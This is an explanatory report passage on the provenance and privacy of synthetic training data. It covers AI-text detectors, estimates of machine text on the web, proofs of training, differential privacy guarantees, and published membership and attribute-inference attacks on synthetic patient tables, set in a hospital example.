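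Detection errors also vary with language and page type. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors and used two of them to measure AI-generated text on the web. Their main detector, Open Pangram, caught 72 percent of fully machine-written English text on a varied benchmark but only 36 percent of machine-written text in other languages. It also flagged 28.5 percent of bilingual web pages from before 2022, when there was very little machine text.

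These detectors judge individual documents. A buyer of training data may care more about whether a whole corpus contains a lot of machine text, and SynthSentry, a screening tool from September 2026, addresses that problem. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, compute three statistics for a corpus:

- how varied its vocabulary is;
- how quickly rare phrases thin out;
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is.

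Machine text tends to have fewer rare phrases, and different models tend to find it predictable to a similar degree. The tool compares the three statistics with those of text written before generative AI became common:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f holds the corpus's three statistics, μ holds their averages in the older text, and Σ records how much they normally vary and move together. A high score s means the corpus is unusual compared with the older human writing. Computing s requires no examples from the generator, so a buyer who doesn't know what the generator was can still use it.

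The results are encouraging but come from very small tests. Myakala and colleagues tested the score on output from model families kept out of the scoring panel, and it separated clean from generated documents with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But each class had only 12 documents, and changing the random seed moved the result by 0.05 to 0.15. The instruction-tuned generator had only 135 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence about text from a current frontier model. Myakala and colleagues have not yet compared SynthSentry with existing detectors.

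Their work on false alarms is the most useful part for a hospital. A simple threshold meant to flag 5 percent of clean text flagged 21 percent of clean clinical documents, because the team had set it using only the 15 documents it had used to fit the tool. Setting the threshold on a separate pool of 100 clean documents lowered the rate to 4.4 percent. The clinical documents came from templates, so the fix still needs testing on real notes.

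The team also tried removing suspicious text before training and found no benefit, because the small model they fine-tuned had learned the test facts perfectly well from the contaminated corpus. Once they removed 75 percent of the text, the tool was deleting genuine documents and the model recalled fewer facts. The full screen is also slow, and would take 155 to 294 days per billion tokens on one processor core, although a graphics processor and batching should cut that a great deal.

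SynthSentry assumes that nobody is trying to evade detection. A seller who passes off generated text as human writing could adjust the text until it looked ordinary. Neither SynthSentry nor the document detectors discussed here can identify which model wrote a passage.

### Proofs of how a developer trained a model

Cryptography offers stronger evidence about the training itself. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The hospital would first publish a digest of its patient files, a short string that commits it to those files without disclosing them. It would then train its generator and produce a proof that the final weights came from running the agreed procedure on the committed files. The company could check the proof without seeing any patient records.

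In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an accepted proof would show with overwhelming probability that the developer did not substitute a forbidden example, skip or reorder training steps, change the agreed settings, or exceed a quota on any kind of data. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a language model's answers to an authorised training dataset while keeping both the dataset and the weights secret.

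Differential privacy is an especially good fit for this kind of proof, since a buyer normally has to trust the maker's ε. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes a system called Confidential-DPproof, which lets a model's owner prove that it trained with the promised differential privacy without revealing the data or the model. A company like Witness Data Factory could use such a proof to back up its claim of ε = 8 for its language models. The proof would not show whether ε = 8 protects patients enough.

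Proofs of training are slow to produce. Confidential-DPproof's published demonstration, which trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny images, took about 100 hours. Kaizen, a 2024 system whose proofs stay small however long training runs, needed 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters and a fraction of a second to check the proof. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

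Other designs are faster. According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), an earlier system called zkDL can prove a pass of training for image networks with tens of millions of parameters in under a minute. *VeriLoRA* extends such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning of language models and claims to be the first to do so. By October 2026, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) had proposed proofs of training for large language models. But the biggest open models have a trillion parameters or more, and no major developer is known to publish a proof that covers a whole pretraining run.

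The hospital's problem is much smaller. A generator for 10,000 rows of patient data can be a modest network, and the hospital only needs to train it once, so a proof may already be practical. But the proof would only cover the computation. If the hospital committed to files in which doctors had missed heart disease in women, it could still produce a valid proof that it trained on them. The digest also doesn't show that the files are what the hospital claims, unless someone independent inspected them first.

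### How much text now comes from models

Knowing how common machine text is helps a buyer judge an undocumented corpus, and the best estimates come from the public web. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran Open Pangram on every page and a second detector on the English ones, then corrected for both detectors' mistakes. They estimated false alarms by counting how many pages from before 2022 the detectors flagged, and misses by using text whose authorship they knew.

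In August 2026, an estimated 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by about 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English. It was 27.5 percent on sites with few links from important sites, 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites, and about 6 percent on government and university sites (.gov and .edu).

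A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower figure. Using the same detector and archive, it found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. The researchers took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots and reported the share that the detector flagged, without correcting for errors.

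Correcting for missed pages can explain only part of the gap. If the detector catches about 72 percent of machine text, 10 percent becomes about 14 percent, still far below 33 percent. The teams also used different cut-offs. Pew's flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other study's flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022. The other study also excluded pages with very little text. The result therefore depends on method more than the narrow error range from Visokay and colleagues, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, suggests. Both studies found a steep rise in AI text and much less of it on .edu and .gov sites.

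New pages contain far more AI-written text. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that those pages aren't a random sample of the web.

These figures describe the raw web, which developers filter heavily before training, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of what is left. Filtering could remove much of the machine text, since a lot of it sits on obscure sites, or it could favour machine text for being fluent and tidy. The growth rates imply that roughly 11 percent of pages had AI text in January 2025, so a corpus that also draws on older snapshots, going back to 2013, would contain a smaller share.

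Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, in much larger quantities. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters whose data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens for training. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web pages, and the rest were mostly multilingual text and code. The developers trained the model on a 17-trillion-token sample of a 20-trillion-token mix. If all the generated text went into the mix, about 40 percent of the model's pretraining data was synthetic.

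NVIDIA's (2026) documentation for its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra lists 226 datasets totalling 14.8 trillion tokens. The synthetic pretraining sets with a stated size add up to about 1.6 trillion tokens, or 11 percent of the total. About twenty more synthetic sets have no stated size, so the true share is probably higher. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic data among the sources for a model pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, but gives no percentage in its account of the training mix.

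Deliberately generated text may therefore make up more of current training corpora than AI text that crawlers picked up by accident. It should also be easier to document, since the developer or its supplier chose the generator.

### The generator's own training data

Model reports don't always identify the models that generated their synthetic data. The Trinity report notes that businesses often need clarity about data provenance, but its account of the 8 trillion synthetic tokens doesn't name the models that wrote them. The A.X K2 report refers only to "stronger open-source models" and the developer's in-house models.

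NVIDIA does far better, naming both the source material and the generator for most of its synthetic pretraining sets. A buyer can see, for example, that Microsoft's phi-4 wrote 428 billion tokens of code-related text from Common Crawl pages, and that various Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote many of the other sets. Knowing the generator is useful to anyone worried about hidden traits. NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally produced reasoning that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and filtered out the examples that matched a list of keywords and patterns.

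But each dataset's entry names the generator, such as phi-4 or Qwen, without describing its training data, which also shaped the text. Records of how a dataset was made rarely describe how its generator was made.

The gap can span several generations of models. One of the generators on NVIDIA's list is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its own R1 model. Its text reflects the training data of at least two earlier models, and a buyer would have to look up each one separately. NVIDIA lists the model as "Unknown" for several datasets it obtained from other companies. For another dataset, it lists the closed models Gemini 3 and GPT-5, and a buyer who tried to trace those would find little beyond whatever summary of training content their developers publish.

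Adobe's image generator Firefly shows how the gap can undermine a marketing claim. Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023 and promoted it as safe for commercial use because it had trained the model on licensed pictures from its Adobe Stock library, openly licensed work and images whose copyright had expired. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5 percent of the training images had come from AI generators, including Midjourney, a rival that artists were already suing over its use of their work. Contributors had made the images with those tools and uploaded them to Adobe Stock, which accepted AI-generated work.

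Adobe replied that it moderates every image submitted to the library, including AI-generated ones, to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. Its paperwork may well have been in order, since contributors had licensed the pictures they uploaded to it. But they couldn't grant permission on behalf of the artists whose work Midjourney had learned from. The images would have passed a licence check, whereas Fairly Trained's rule, which also applies to generators, would have required Adobe to find out what Midjourney trained on.

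## Privacy proofs: what differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what the hospital's 10,000 synthetic patients can reveal about the real ones, and a maker who applies it correctly can prove the limit holds before releasing anything. A truthful record of how the synthetic patients were made doesn't set such a limit. However, the limit covers only one specific quantity, and buyers can easily assume it covers more.

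### The definition

Suppose the hospital runs its procedure on all its files, and then again without the record of one patient, Maria. The procedure involves randomness, so each possible output has some probability. The procedure is differentially private if leaving out Maria, or any other patient, barely changes those probabilities.

Ponomareva and colleagues give the standard formula. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

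Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any event that interests an attacker, such as "the synthetic data includes a 34-year-old woman with Fabry disease". If δ is zero, Maria's record can make an event at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 22,000 times at ε = 10. The guarantee also holds with D and D′ swapped, so her record can't make an event less likely by more than the same factor. δ is a small allowance for events that exceed this limit.

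The inequality holds for any attacker, even one who knows every other patient's record, has enormous computing power and can link the release to other databases.

### From ε to an attacker's odds

Bayes' rule turns ε into a statement about belief. An attacker's odds that Maria was a patient, after seeing the release, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much likelier the release is with her record than without it. With δ at zero, that multiplier is at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach a probability of at most

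e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

An attacker who starts out 50 percent confident that a record was in the training data can reach at most 73 percent at ε = 1, 95 percent at ε = 3 and 99.995 percent at ε = 10. For an attacker who starts at 1 percent, the limits are 2.7 percent, 17 percent and 99.6 percent. At ε = 10, this calculation rules out almost nothing. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may fall far short of them.

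### Training a generator with noise

Neural generators learn in small steps. At each step, ordinary training software takes a batch of records and calculates how to change the model's weights to fit them better. The differentially private version, DP-SGD, changes this step in two ways:

1. The software calculates a separate weight change, or gradient, for each patient in a randomly chosen batch. If a patient's gradient is longer than a fixed length C, the software shrinks it to C. This step, known as clipping, means that even the most unusual patient can pull the model only so far.
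2. The software adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC. It then divides by the batch size and updates the weights.

Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the software tracks the total over the run and converts it into ε and δ. ε falls with more noise and rises with more steps. Clipping each patient's gradient separately is slow, and the method needs large batches to keep the noise from obscuring the signal. For synthetic text, Ponomareva and colleagues advise against fine-tuning a language model this way on fewer than about 5,000 examples.

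For tables, simpler methods still dominate. The maker counts how many patients have each combination of values in a few columns, adds noise to the counts, and builds a synthetic table that matches the noisy counts as closely as possible. Each patient adds at most one to any count, so the maker can calculate how much noise to add.

### Why everything downstream inherits the limit

Once the hospital has a differentially private generator, nothing anyone does with the generator alone can weaken the guarantee. This is called the post-processing property.

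Let g be any later use of the generator, such as sampling a million rows or training a diagnostic model on them. Pick any set T of final results, and let S be the set of generators that g turns into a result in T. The final result lands in T exactly when the generator lands in S. So

Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

which is the original guarantee applied to the final result. If g uses random numbers, imagine drawing them all in advance. The inequality holds for each possible draw, so it also holds on average.

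The hospital can therefore release ten thousand rows or ten billion at the same ε, which also covers the company's student model and any model trained on that student's output. The company can also mix in other data, but the hospital's guarantee doesn't cover any real records of the same patients in that data.

The proof's stated ε no longer holds once someone uses the source records again. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) note in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that retraining on the sensitive data adds to the privacy loss. If the hospital refits its generator every year at ε = 1, a patient whose record stays in the files for five years has a combined ε of up to 5. Picking the best synthetic records by comparing them with real ones also adds to the loss. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest that a maker with a total ε of 10 might allocate 9 to training and 1 to this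 selection. Many vendors also leak information by calculating similarity scores from the source records and showing them to clients without adding noise.

### What the guarantee doesn't cover

The definition doesn't specify how small ε should be. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (2026), an interview published by SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, reports that makers often use 5 to 10 to keep the data useful. Two certificates with the same ε may not be comparable, because some makers define neighbouring datasets by removing a record and others by replacing one. The replacement guarantee is about twice as strong at the same ε.

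The maker chooses the unit that the guarantee protects. If each row is a hospital admission and Maria was admitted five times, a guarantee of ε = 1 per row gives her weaker protection, about ε = 5. An attacker who starts at even odds could reach 99.3 percent certainty about her, rather than the 73 percent possible at ε = 1. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's rows as one unit, but that requires more noise and reliable patient identifiers.

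Even protecting each person's data may not fully protect Maria, because facts about her may appear in other people's records. If she has Huntington's disease, which is hereditary, her children's discharge letters may mention it as family history. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a fact spread over five people's data still has some protection, but at roughly five times the ε.

Differential privacy doesn't hide conclusions about groups, and it would be useless for research if it did. Suppose an insurer learns from the synthetic data that welders have high rates of lung disease, and raises Maria's premium because she is a welder. The insurer would have learned this without her record, so her privacy guarantee holds even though the release has harmed her. The hospital's tendency to miss heart disease in women also remains in the synthetic data despite the added noise, because the pattern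 appears in thousands of records.

If the generator is a fine-tuned language model, the guarantee normally covers only the fine-tuning data. Witness Data Factory's ε = 8, for example, doesn't cover the web pages used to pretrain its generator, LLaMA 3. If those pages include a patient's blog about her illness, the guarantee doesn't protect it. The guarantee also holds only if the software implements the mathematics correctly, and some software has failed to do so.

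The last gap is δ. A procedure that prints each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise prints nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0, the strictest possible value. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.00001, it still has about a one in ten chance of printing at least one patient's record. Makers commonly choose δ a little below one divided by the number of patients, which for this hospital would allow a chance of about one in three.

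No sensible maker would use that procedure, but in ordinary procedures, the failures δ allows can fall on rare records. Suppose the hospital counts the patients with each diagnosis, adds noise to the counts, and publishes a list of only the diagnoses whose noisy counts reach a threshold. If Maria is the only patient with Fabry disease, it can appear on the list only if her record was in the files. An attacker who sees it there knows for certain that the hospital has such a patient, and δ limits only how often this happens. Patients with common diagnoses don't face this risk.

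Some methods never produce an output that proves a patient's presence outright. Adding Gaussian noise to counts is one of them, as Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. But a certificate that gives only ε and δ doesn't show whether the maker used such a method.

### Why accurate answers to many questions reveal the data

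Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that no method can answer too many questions too accurately without revealing the data, so a better generator cannot avoid the noise.

Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 patients has one secret fact, such as whether they have HIV. An attacker who can pick out patients by birth date and postcode asks, for every possible group of patients, how many have HIV. Each answer is off by at most E patients. The attacker then looks for any list of 10,000 guesses, one per patient, that fits every answer to within E.

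Any list that fits the published answers must be nearly correct. Take the group of patients who have HIV but whom the list marks as negative. The true count for this group is its full size, and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E patients are wrongly marked as positive, so the list has at most 4E errors. If every answer is accurate to within 100 patients, the attacker gets at least 96 percent of the patients right.

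Nobody can ask about every possible group among 10,000 patients. Dinur and Nissim also showed, however, that asking about a manageable number of randomly chosen groups is enough to reconstruct most of the private data if the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients, which is 100 here. This matters for synthetic data because anyone who has a synthetic table can run unlimited queries on it. A vendor therefore cannot truthfully promise both that its data matches the original on any analysis and that it reveals nothing about anyone.

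### Why accurate private tables are hard to make

Producing an accurate private table can be much harder than producing accurate private answers, even for a modest list of questions. Ullman and Vadhan (2020), in *PCPs and the Hardness of Generating Synthetic Data*, studied tables of yes-or-no columns and their two-way marginals, which capture the simplest relationships between columns, such as the share of patients who are diabetic and smoke. A hospital can easily publish a noisy list of these shares.

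If one-way functions exist, then provably no efficient differentially private algorithm can turn every possible dataset into a synthetic table that approximately preserves all of its two-way marginals. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the data. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist.

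The argument builds on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. It uses a dataset in which each row is a digitally signed message, encoded so that checks on only a few columns at a time can confirm that the signature is genuine. A synthetic table that preserves the right statistics must contain rows that pass most of those checks. An attacker can decode a message with a valid signature from such a row. If the message came from the original dataset, the table has leaked a record. If it didn't, the algorithm has forged a signature, which a secure signature scheme makes infeasible. So an efficient algorithm that preserves the right statistics on such data must reproduce a real row.

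Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) extended the result to numerical data in *Computational Hardness of Private Coreset*. They proved, under the same assumption, that no efficient private algorithm can produce sufficiently accurate coresets, which are sets of points that can stand in for a dataset when an analyst groups it into clusters.

These theorems rely on datasets made of digital signatures, so they don't rule out the hospital's project. Some algorithms work for every dataset, but one early method takes time that grows with 2^d, where d is the number of yes-or-no columns. That is about a million for 20 columns and a billion billion for 60. According to *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), researchers have responded to the hardness result by using rules of thumb or restricting the data or questions they handle. Ponomareva and colleagues find that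 the practical methods often beat the theoretical ones on real datasets but have few or no formal guarantees of quality. A hospital can therefore prove that its synthetic data is private, but it normally has to measure how accurate the data is.

### Turning ε into concrete risks

Regulators and hospitals care about re-identification and about attackers learning a diagnosis, and ε measures neither directly. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, derived a single formula that covers both, along with the reconstruction of whole records:

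success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is how often the attacker's best guess would be right without the release. The function f describes the procedure's privacy in more detail than one pair of ε and δ can. For any false alarm rate, it gives the lowest miss rate an attacker could achieve when testing whether a record was used. The formula works because a release that ignored Maria's record would give the attacker at most the baseline chance of guessing right, and f limits how much including her record can raise that chance.

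The same ε and δ can give very different limits on risk, depending on the calculation. The state-level results of the 2020 US Census satisfy ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard calculation, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. The limit is 73 points under an earlier refined method and 52 under the formula from Kulynych and colleagues. They also found that their formula allows about 20 percent less noise for the same risk, which raised a model's accuracy from 52 to 70 percent in one text classification task.

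For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues report that the Census release raises the attacker's success by less than 0.001 percentage points. But an attacker who guesses "healthy" for everybody is already right 99.99 percent of the time, so no release could add more than 0.01 points. The small increase is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker could pick out the few people who are ill. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that a maker could make a release look safer by choosing a misleadingly low baseline, and they call for transparency about how makers choose it.

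The formula also needs information that certificates rarely include. Terada and colleagues show how much one pair of numbers can leave out, using the Census Bureau's redistricting data, for which the Bureau announced ε = 19.61. Taken alone, that ε would allow an attacker who wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members to correctly flag practically every member. The Bureau's underlying guarantee caps the share of members correctly flagged at 70 percent, the same as a pure guarantee (one with δ = 0) of ε = 4.25 at that rate of false alarms. The announced ε was the sum of two separately rounded values, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. Converting the combined guarantee instead gives 17.44.

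A maker can also lower its reported ε by choosing a larger δ, without changing the procedure. For models trained with DP-SGD, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends instead reporting μ, the parameter of a Gaussian curve that closely approximates f. Readers can work out attack rates from μ.

### The hospital at ε = 1 and ε = 8

Suppose the hospital has one row per patient and chooses 50 tables of counts to preserve, such as age group by diagnosis. It adds Gaussian noise to every count and builds its synthetic patients from the noisy counts. Removing Maria changes one count in each table by one, so the full set of counts moves by a distance of √50 (about 7.1). For Gaussian noise, μ is that distance divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With δ = 0.00001, μ can be at most about 0.27 for ε = 1 and about 1.67 for ε = 8.

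The table gives the noise and the most an attacker could achieve, using the formulas from Kulynych and colleagues and from Terada and colleagues.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical noise on each count | 26 patients | 4 patients |
| Highest certainty that Maria was a patient, from even odds, outside the rare cases δ allows | 73% | 99.97% |
| Average share of correct guesses about membership, from even odds | 55% | 80% |
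| Members caught by an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members | 2% | 25% |
| Chance of naming Maria's diagnosis, from ten equally likely ones | 16% | 65% |
| Chance of reconstructing a record that a blind guess gets right once in a million | 4 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second and third rows differ so much at ε = 8 because 99.97 percent is for the most revealing output an attacker could see, while 80 percent is an average over all outputs. Both figures are for an attacker who already knows the other 9,999 records, so a realistic attacker would probably do worse.

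At ε = 1 the protection is strong, and counts of common conditions stay accurate. If 2,000 patients have diabetes, noise of 26 is an error of about 1 percent. But if 12 patients have a rare condition, the same noise could reduce that count to zero or triple it, so the company shouldn't train on those records. At ε = 8 the 12 patients remain visible as a group, but each has much less protection.

The hospital can reduce the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee by measuring fewer tables. If the diagnostic model needs only 10 of the 50, measuring just those would cut the noise at ε = 1 from 26 patients to 12. The synthetic data would then be unreliable for relationships that those tables leave out, so the certificate would need to list the tables as well as ε.

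## Attack experiments: recovering source records from synthetic data

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn, whereas an attack experiment measures how well one attacker does against one generator. A successful attack proves that a release leaks at least what the attack recovered, but a failed one proves much less because somebody may invent a better attack later. Many generators have no privacy proof, so experiments are the main evidence of how much they leak.

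### How an experiment works

The results depend heavily on what the attacker can access. In a no-box attack, the attacker has only the synthetic dataset, usually with some similar real records from elsewhere. Some attackers also know which algorithm produced the data, so they can train their own generators to practise on. Others can query the actual generator to produce unlimited synthetic patient records or, with some models, to get the probability it assigns to a particular record. Attackers with the most access have the generator's full parameters.

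A hospital that emails a file to the company mostly has to worry about no-box attackers. But Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that sharing data this way is becoming less common. Until about 2022, vendors usually generated one dataset and discarded the model, whereas newer products let customers query the generator or retrain it.

To test whether synthetic data reveals that Maria was a patient, a researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to include her record or someone else's in the source records. The researcher trains a generator on those records, samples a synthetic dataset and gives it to an attacker, who guesses whether Maria's record was included. An attacker who is right half the time over many rounds is doing no better than chance.

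An attacker who knows the algorithm can collect similar records, train some generators with Maria's record and some without it, and then train a classifier to tell which synthetic datasets came from generators trained with her record. Researchers call these generators shadow models.

Most attacks give each person a score, and the attacker flags everyone above some threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), the measure used earlier for SynthSentry, summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen person whose record was used scores higher than a randomly chosen person whose record wasn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

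AUC can hide serious leaks. If an attacker identifies 500 of the 10,000 patients with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, the AUC is only 0.525. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of patients the attacker correctly identifies while wrongly flagging, for example, one outsider in a thousand.

An attack needs a low false positive rate because outsiders far outnumber patients. Suppose the hospital serves a city of a million people. An attacker who correctly identifies 5 percent of the patients and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else gets a list of 500 patients and 9,900 outsiders, which is nearly useless. If the attacker wrongly flags only 0.1 percent, the list has 990 outsiders, and about a third of the people on it are patients.

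### Why rare patients are most exposed

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, ran the coin-toss experiment on hospital records from Texas and on Adult, a standard dataset of personal records. For each dataset, they picked five random people and five outliers. The Texas outliers included patients with very high bills or unusually severe illness. The attacker knew the generator's algorithm and had 10,000 similar records for training shadow models. The source and synthetic datasets had 1,000 records each.

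The attack barely worked against the randomly chosen people. Against four of the five Texas outliers, however, the attacker was right more than 60 percent of the time on average across three generators without formal privacy protection. For one outlier, the attacker was right more than 99 percent of the time with CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables.

If 400 of the hospital's patients are diabetic men in their seventies, nobody could notice the removal of one, because random sampling alone typically moves the synthetic count by about 20. But if Maria is the only patient with Fabry disease, and the generator learns its list of possible diagnoses from the files, the disease can appear only if her record was used. A generator that reproduces the disease's rate exactly would include it in about 63 percent of releases of 10,000 rows, so an attacker who searches for the word "Fabry"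 would detect the use of her record that often, with no false alarms.

The hospital can't easily predict which outliers are at risk. With CTGAN, the attacker was right more than 85 percent of the time about three of the Texas outliers. With a much simpler generator that samples each column independently, the same attack was right only about 62 percent of the time about the best protected of the three. The simple generator wasn't safe either. In the Adult data, an attacker who looked at correlations between columns, which this generator isn't designed to preserve, was right more than 84 percent of the time about one person.

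Differential privacy should have prevented this, but flaws in the software left some outliers exposed. Stadler and colleagues tested published implementations of two differentially private generators at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting that should limit an attacker to being right about 55 percent of the time. For two of the five Texas outliers, the attacker was right more than 95 percent of the time. The programs had read each column's range and list of categories directly from the patient files, a step the privacy calculation didn't include. As a result, a record with a unique diagnosis or a very large bill showed up in the output despite the noise.

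Once the team supplied those ranges separately, most outliers got the promised protection. The team took the ranges from a different year's records and a public description of the dataset, and doubts that most data holders would have anything similar. A hospital whose data is valuable because it is unique may struggle to find a public substitute.

Traditional anonymisation didn't clearly do better than synthetic data. The team also tested a procedure described by NHS England that removes rows with rare categories, caps extreme values and coarsens dates and places. It protected two of the Texas outliers well, but an attacker could detect the other three at least 85 percent of the time using one of the attack methods tested. Synthetic data from a Bayesian network, which models the dependencies between columns, protected those three better.

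### Attacks that reach ordinary patients

How safe most of the 10,000 patients are depends on what the attacker wants to learn, as *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) found. Random people have near-perfect protection against an attacker who wants to know whether they were patients. The paper's attacker already knows that Maria was a patient and wants to learn one fact about her, such as whether she has diabetes.

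The attack uses Dinur and Nissim's idea that accurate answers to many questions reveal the data. The attacker needs the synthetic data and every column of the real file except the secret one. Suppose 30 percent of the synthetic women in their seventies have diabetes. If the attacker knows that the real file contains 1,200 such women, about 360 of them probably have diabetes. The attacker makes the same estimate for thousands of overlapping groups, such as smokers from one postcode or men on a particular drug. Each person belongs to many groups, and the attacker looks for the set of guesses that best fits all the estimates:

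minimise Σⱼ |rⱼ − Qⱼ(t)|, with every tᵢ between 0 and 1

Here tᵢ is the guess for patient i, rⱼ is the estimated number of diabetics in group j, and Qⱼ(t) is the number the guesses imply. Standard optimisation software solves this problem, and the attacker then rounds each tᵢ to yes or no. Even the largest version took under half an hour and about 3 gigabytes of memory.

A good guess about Maria might come from general medical knowledge rather than a leak of her record. To rule that out, the researchers replaced the target's secret with the result of a coin toss before training the generator. General knowledge can't predict a coin toss, so any accuracy above 50 percent had to come from the target's own record.

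The experiments used samples of 1,000 records from US census surveys and San Francisco fire department calls. One of the generators, RAP, builds a table to match a chosen set of counts, like the private table methods described earlier but without the noise. The attacker recovered the secret 87.4 percent of the time on the census data and 94.8 percent on the fire data.

Those figures are for a release of a million synthetic records. With 1,000 records, accuracy fell to about 72 and 73 percent, and with 100 records to about 55 percent on both. A larger sample reveals more about the generator, and so about the records it was trained on. A test on a small sample will therefore understate the risk of releasing a large one.

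CTGAN resisted this attack, which stayed near 50 percent accuracy at every size. But its statistics were poor, with average errors above 20 percent in every test. No generator in the study without differential privacy kept average errors below 20 percent while holding the best attack below 60 percent accuracy. A Bayesian network came closest, with the best attack reaching 60.8 percent. Resisting one attack doesn't show that a generator is safe from others, since CTGAN exposed the Texas outlier almost every time.

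Adding differential privacy at ε = 10 cut the attack's success rate on RAP's census data by 38.4 percentage points, to the level of guessing. The theoretical guarantee at ε = 10 is so weak that it would allow a far more successful attack. The protection also reduced accuracy, and the private version of RAP balanced privacy and accuracy better than the ordinary version only at ε = 100 and only on the census data.

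The attack's main weakness is that it requires a copy of the hospital's files with just one column missing, which few people have. Such copies do exist when an organisation publishes the same data twice. Annamalai and colleagues cite the US Survey of Income and Program Participation, which the Census Bureau released both as individual records and as synthetic data linked to tax information. A hospital that has already shared de-identified records with an insurer would be in a similar position. The experiments also used only 1,000 records, so an attack on 10,000 patients would have to solve for ten times as many unknowns.

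### Attacks using only the release

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, assume the attacker knows much less. The attacker has the synthetic data, some similar real records, and the record of the person they're asking about, but doesn't know how the hospital made the data.

The attack, called Gen-LRA, exploits the tendency of generators to produce too many records close to the ones they trained on. The attacker uses the similar records, R, to estimate how common each kind of patient is. They then add Maria's record, x, to R, estimate again, and check whether the synthetic patients most like her have become easier to explain:

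score(x) = Σ [log p(s | R with x) − log p(s | R)]

The sum runs over the ten synthetic records s closest to Maria's, and p(s | R) is the estimate, based on R, of how common records like s are. The researchers show that a nearby synthetic record adds to the score roughly in proportion to its closeness divided by how common such patients normally are. A synthetic near-match for Maria counts about 100 times as much if patients like her are 100 times rarer. Ten synthetic Fabry patients close to Maria are therefore much more surprising than ten synthetic diabetics close to an ordinary diabetic.

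In one study, researchers tested nine attacks on 1,525 synthetic datasets, made from 35 real datasets with nine generators. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 38.6 percent of them, more than twice the share of any other attack. Its AUC was still modest, averaging 0.59 over the 100 runs with the highest scores. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, it identified about 5 percent of the people in the source records.

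Five percent of the hospital's patients would be 500 people, but the attack could also wrongly flag about 3,000 others in the hospital's city. The researchers tested at most 1,000 outsiders per dataset, and finding no false alarms among 1,000 people is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 0.3 percent. Some of the highest-scoring runs also scored well partly by luck. The evidence supports a real but usually small leak, which is much worse with some generators. RealTabFormer, which builds on a language model and often writes near-exact copies of its training records, accounted for 42 of the 100 runs with the highest AUC.

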